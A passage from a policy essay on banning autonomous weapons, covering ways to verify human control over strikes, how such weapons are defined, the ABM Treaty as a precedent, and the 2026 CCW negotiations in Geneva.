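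This result favours a glass box with its own sensor, which is closer to the log that worked. Gubrud and Altmann would let the box on the weapon detect a shot by itself, through a signal from the weapon, or both. A box that relies only on the weapon's signal is like the log that failed, because software that hides an attack can also withhold the signal. Even a box with its own sensor can record nothing if the state removes the box or uses an unregistered weapon.

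Outside evidence would have to fill that gap. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) suggests examining drones that have been shot down. A drone that cannot receive commands almost certainly acted autonomously, and one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. Sensors near the battlefield could also measure how fast drones react. Kallenborn warns that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and that a mass of drones following programmed routes can look like an autonomous swarm.

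Secrecy is easier to handle, because the hashes reveal nothing and the information in a recording should no longer affect the fighting by the time a state hands it over. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar scheme for AI chips that also allows delayed access. It warns that such audits can expose sensitive information and take skilled engineers a lot of time. A delay of several months would protect a battle plan, but a recording could also show how good a camera is, and an enemy could still find that useful years later.

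The scheme works least well for weapons that destroy themselves in the attack, because the glass box on board is lost. Altmann proposes sending the weapon's data to the control station before the attack and computing both hashes there. Both records would then come from the control station, with no independent record kept on the weapon. Jamming could also cut the link before the data arrived. He lists these weapons, and cheating in general, among the problems that still need research.

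Cost is another difficulty with such weapons. Altmann calls the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. This is plausible for a large drone that costs millions, but Kallenborn reports that Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones, most of which they expect to lose. Registering and equipping every one of them would be a huge task.

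Even a perfect record would come too late to prevent a war that two swarms started by accident. The scheme can deter states from breaking the rule and help to punish those that do, but it cannot reassure a government in a crisis that the swarm across the border is under human control. Gubrud and Altmann partly accept this. They consider their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and non-strategic military targets, but expect that strategic dangers may need stronger measures. The scheme therefore addresses the legal objection to autonomous weapons better than the objection that they threaten stability, which Altmann considers more important.

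### Old definitions and today's drones

The ban proposed in 2005 applied only to "re-usable" vehicles, so it would not cover one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets and explode. These drones are now among the most widely used crewless weapons. Altmann closed this gap in 2013 by counting a vehicle as armed if it "carries a weapon or acts as a weapon". He exempted existing cruise missiles and some older target-seeking weapons, but not new types.

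States in Geneva have moved towards a definition based on what a weapon does. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), drafted by the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, describes such weapons as combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The definition does not depend on a weapon's size or on whether it can be reused. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) has called the definition workable and urged states not to weaken it. A one-way drone would meet the definition if it found its own target, but probably not if a pilot steered it all the way or if it flew to programmed coordinates.

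The size limit has fared worse. Altmann thought in 2005 that larger machines could do most civilian jobs as well or better, and that toy makers would probably not resist much. Since then, camera drones less than half a metre across have become ordinary consumer goods. A ban today would have to take them away from hobbyists, farmers, film crews and rescue services, so it would no longer be preventive in any useful sense. Altmann's 2024 article does not repeat the proposal and mentions size only as something states should declare about their remotely controlled weapons.

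Small drones also make it harder for inspectors to check the broad ban by eye, which was its main advantage. Soldiers can fit a civilian drone with a grenade in a workshop and remove the grenade before an inspection. The numerical caps of 2013 are also outdated. Altmann wanted the limits for light armed aircraft to be no more than a few times the limits for full-size ones, which in Europe ranged from hundreds to a few thousand per country. Drone numbers in the war in Ukraine have exceeded that scale by a factor of hundreds.

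### Would a ban hold back civilian AI?

Altmann and Sauer argue that a ban on autonomous weapons would apply to a military practice and would leave AI and robotics alone. This answers the concern that a ban could cripple useful research or be impossible to enforce, because the same technology also steers cars and warehouse robots. States have already adopted a protocol that forbids blinding laser weapons but leaves other lasers legal. Many companies appeared to agree with such an approach. In August 2017, 116 leaders of AI and robotics firms urged the UN to step up its efforts on arms control.

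Limiting the technology itself would not work well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines how states could use models, data and code to check compliance with rules on the largest AI systems, but notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. A treaty that capped only the largest systems could therefore miss the software that guides an attack drone.

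Leaving civilian development unrestricted is compatible with a ban on autonomous attack, but not with Altmann's old size limit, which would have applied to civilian machines however they were used. But if companies remain free to develop every component, a state that leaves the treaty can have autonomous weapons soon afterwards, and the other parties will have little time to respond.

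## Can states agree on limits before a weapon is deployed?

States have agreed on limits in advance several times. In his 2026 article, Altmann finds preventive elements in ten agreements:

- the Antarctic Treaty (1959) and the Outer Space Treaty (1967)
- the partial and comprehensive bans on nuclear tests (1963 and 1996)
- the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968)
- the conventions on biological weapons (1972), environmental modification (1977) and chemical weapons (1993)
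- the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972)
- the protocol on blinding laser weapons (1995)

The modest term "preventive elements" is appropriate, because armies had used poison gas on a huge scale long before the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, and five states already had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Altmann also concedes that these agreements did not significantly slow the qualitative arms race (the competition for better weapons rather than more of them) during or after the Cold War.

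### Blinding lasers

The 1995 protocol bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, and states adopted it before any army had used such weapons widely. Soldiers may still use lasers for other purposes, such as disabling an enemy's optical equipment, even if the beam happens to blind someone.

Altmann and Sauer would write a ban on autonomous weapons in the same form as the ban on blinding lasers, but that similarity does not make such a ban likely. Blinding lasers had a single use, which governments thought cruel and armies hardly needed, so they were easy to give up. Autonomy can be added to almost any weapon, and it could let weapons react faster and keep working when communications are jammed. Missile defence is a better test of whether states can agree on limits before deployment, because both superpowers wanted it.

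### How the ABM Treaty came about

The United States and the Soviet Union began research on shooting down ballistic missiles soon after the Second World War, and both went on to develop and test defensive systems. Three German security researchers, Dickow, Hansel and Mutschler (2015), in *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle*, use two simple games to explain why the two governments first raced and then stopped. Each state chooses whether to arm, and ranks the outcomes from 3 (best) to 0 (worst):

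| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| It arms and the other does not | 3 | 3 |
| Neither arms | 2 | 1 |
| Both arm | 1 | 2 |
| The other arms and it does not | 0 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, both states would rather hold back together than race, but each fears that the other will cheat. They can still cooperate if each holds back as long as the other does and arms if the other arms. New weapons take years to develop, so each state has time to respond. In a deadlock, both states prefer to race even though they know the other will too, so they have no reason to negotiate limits.

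Dickow and colleagues think the superpowers were in a deadlock over missile defence until the mid-1960s, when scientists began to change how governments ranked the outcomes. In 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe explained in *Scientific American* that the planned defences could not protect a country from nuclear missiles and would lead both sides to build more of them. A working defence would also have been dangerous, because it could have removed the other side's ability to retaliate. This view prevailed first in the United States, and American scientists then passed it to their Soviet colleagues.

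The treaty of 1972 allowed each side a small number of land-based interceptors at two sites. It banned the development, testing and deployment of mobile systems and of those based at sea, in the air or in space. The negotiators also had to solve two practical problems:

- Rockets and radars have civilian uses. The treaty therefore covered them only if a state had built, deployed or tested them for missile defence, and space programmes could continue.
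- The United States was ahead in the technology and seemed to have more to lose. Parallel talks on long-range missiles evened out the bargain, because the Soviet Union was building new heavy missiles that Washington wanted to limit.

The success was partial, since the two governments let missiles with multiple warheads go ahead. It was also temporary, as the United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001. Dickow and colleagues conclude that such a treaty can collapse once a decisive party no longer believes it brings security.

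In 1983, President Reagan proposed a missile defence using beam weapons in space. In 1987, an American Physical Society study found that crucial components would have to improve by several orders of magnitude, and by the early 1990s the US government had turned away from the idea. In 2025, President Trump revived the aim of defending the whole country against all missiles. Altmann considers this aim no more credible than it was forty or sixty years ago.

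### Why autonomous weapons are a harder case

Any preventive limit faces the timing problem that Petermann and colleagues described in 1996. The ABM Treaty partly overcame it because both sides had tested their systems and knew roughly what they could do, but had not yet deployed them on a large scale. For military robots, Dickow and colleagues suggest criteria such as the type and number of weapons, the autonomous functions, the sensors and the degree of human control. A treaty would ban any system that crossed the thresholds on several criteria together. Experience with civilian robots would help negotiators refine the definitions. A rule that a human must decide on every attack needs even less foresight, because it applies whatever the machine's design.

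A more serious objection is that states will not give up a large advantage or trust their rivals to do so. Dickow and colleagues accepted in 2015 that the leading states were in a deadlock over robots. The United States saw its lead as a military advantage, and China and Russia wanted to catch up. Dickow and colleagues hoped that the leading states would learn about the dangers of a race, as the superpowers had, and that China's progress would make limits more attractive to Washington by evening out the gains. So far this has not happened, and the United States was among the states that resisted a binding treaty in November 2026.

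Two differences from the 1960s may help explain why. Garwin and Bethe appealed to the superpowers' own security, whereas campaigners against autonomous weapons have relied mainly on legal and ethical arguments, which have persuaded the leading military powers much less. Altmann's stability argument is closer to the kind that worked in 1972. The other difference is how quickly a state could break an agreement. A missile-defence system takes years to build, so a state that sees its rival cheating has time to respond, but a state that already has remotely controlled drones might make them autonomous with a software update.

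The spread of civilian technology is a weaker objection, because a treaty can restrict only military uses, as the ABM Treaty did with rockets and radars. But it would still make it easier for a state to break out of the treaty.

Governments that oppose a treaty rely most openly on the claim that existing law is enough. In a paper for the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the Russian Federation (2024) wrote that international law, including humanitarian law, fully applies to autonomous weapons and "does not need to be adapted" to them. The United States also argues that existing law is enough. Under Article 36 of an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, states are already supposed to review whether new weapons would be lawful, but Altmann and Sauer point out that only a few do and none has to share the results. Humanitarian law also does little to prevent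 an accidental war between swarms, the danger that concerns Altmann most.

### The "window of opportunity"

In 2017 Altmann and Sauer thought states had a "window of opportunity" to ban autonomous weapons. Some countries were ahead in the technology, but states were not yet clearly divided into those with the weapons and those without. Nineteen governments had called for a ban, and no party to the CCW had argued unambiguously for developing and deploying the weapons. Altmann and Sauer expected the window to close once a leading state set a precedent, because its rivals would then hurry to catch up and could outpace any negotiation.

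Altmann and Sauer rejected a code of conduct, a deal among the major powers, and a moratorium. A moratorium would allow time for research, but they thought it unwise because states could break it so easily with civilian technology.

A state could break a ban as easily as a moratorium, so the risk of violation is not a convincing reason to prefer a ban. Altmann and Sauer admit that both would be hard to verify, but argue that a ban might promise enough benefits for states to put resources into solving this problem. Dickow and colleagues are more favourable to moratoriums, and suggest that states could mutually pause deployment and use while they negotiate.

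### The talks in Geneva

The UN Human Rights Council discussed autonomous weapons in 2013, and the subject moved to the CCW the following year. After three years of informal meetings, the parties set up a formal expert group. In 2019 the group adopted eleven principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Its later mandates changed slowly. In 2021 the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and in 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025).

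Meanwhile, support for a treaty grew. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign for a treaty. The campaign's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) lists more than 70 states that had said so by August 2026, and 130 that had at some point backed binding rules. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In March 2026, the expert group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that states would realistically miss this deadline (Al-Monitor, 2026).

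The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations (2026). The price was a weaker text. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. In about 15 hours of bargaining, American and Russian delegates had negotiators remove three requirements:

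- that autonomous systems work predictably and reliably
- that states take ethical considerations into account
- that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike

Each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The United States was also revising its own rules. A 2023 Pentagon directive provided for human judgement in the use of such weapons, but in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. The new version had not appeared by late September.

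In October seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a draft protocol within a year. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer then suggested a 2028 deadline, with 15 days of negotiation in each of the two years. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, although their votes do not commit them to a treaty.

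The CCW's Review Conference opened on 16 November, and a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank during the week. By Thursday evening, every operative part was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still contained an instruction to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which advocates a treaty, but news agencies describe the outcome similarly. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as an opponent alongside the United States and Russia.

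The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short. Both views have some merit. The parties had already used the verb "elaborate" in 2021, and any one of the 128 can still block the instrument. But they are now to produce a whole instrument by a fixed date, whereas the earlier mandates referred to measures and elements.

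### Would a ban still be preventive?

Autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield, although it is hard to tell how many. Stop Killer Robots says that armed forces are now deploying them, for example in Ukraine. But activists cited by ABC News say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few cases and have not been widely rolled out. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) describes the Russian systems in Ukraine as semi-autonomous, which usually means that a person selects the target and software does part of the rest.

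The answer also depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Israel's Harpy drone circles for hours and attacks a radar station when it detects the right signal. Both the Harpy and the Phalanx gun fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, and both were in service well before 2017. Altmann and Sauer could write that autonomous weapons were not yet operational only because they classed fixed defensive guns as automatic rather than autonomous, and they admitted that many systems fell into a grey area.

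A ban on every weapon that selects and attacks its own targets would no longer be preventive, because some are already deployed. Strictly speaking, it would not have been preventive in 2017 either. A ban could still be preventive for large swarms that fight each other at machine speed, and for the routine use of machines that choose which people to kill. Altmann fears these uses most, and armed forces have not yet introduced them on a large scale. The war in Ukraine gives both sides a strong reason to introduce them, since jamming defeats drones that need a pilot.

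### A treaty without the military powers

States that want binding rules have two ways around the veto. The first is to use Article 8 of the CCW, which lets any party propose a new protocol in writing. Stop Killer Robots explains that a conference must follow if a majority, at least 65 parties, agrees. In August 2026, 66 parties had accepted the expert group's draft as a basis for negotiation. That would be enough if they all backed a conference, but a state that accepts the draft may still hesitate to confront Russia and the United States over procedure.

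The other way is to negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The Russian Federation has called moving the issue to any other forum, including the UN, "counterproductive". Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people now have no choice but to negotiate elsewhere.

Such a treaty would probably not bind the states that matter most. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and Al-Monitor notes that European states have recently withdrawn from it because of Russian threats. A treaty among willing states could still restrain its members, make it harder for companies in those countries to supply the weapons, and put some pressure on outsiders to justify themselves. This would serve the humanitarian aim but do little for stability, because the danger of an accidental war is greatest between powers with comparable swarms,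 and those powers would probably stay outside. For Altmann's main purpose, a narrow agreement that included the United States, Russia and China would be more useful than a complete ban without them, although he and Sauer rejected a deal among major powers as unrealistic.

In an article published in March 2026, eight months before the Review Conference, Altmann called the geopolitical situation "extremely unfavorable for preventive arms control". He still wants researchers to assess new military technologies soon, both to have proposals ready if relations between the powers improve and because he thinks the research can help improve them. The history of missile defence gives him some grounds for this hope, since Garwin and Bethe published their warning four years before the superpowers signed a treaty.
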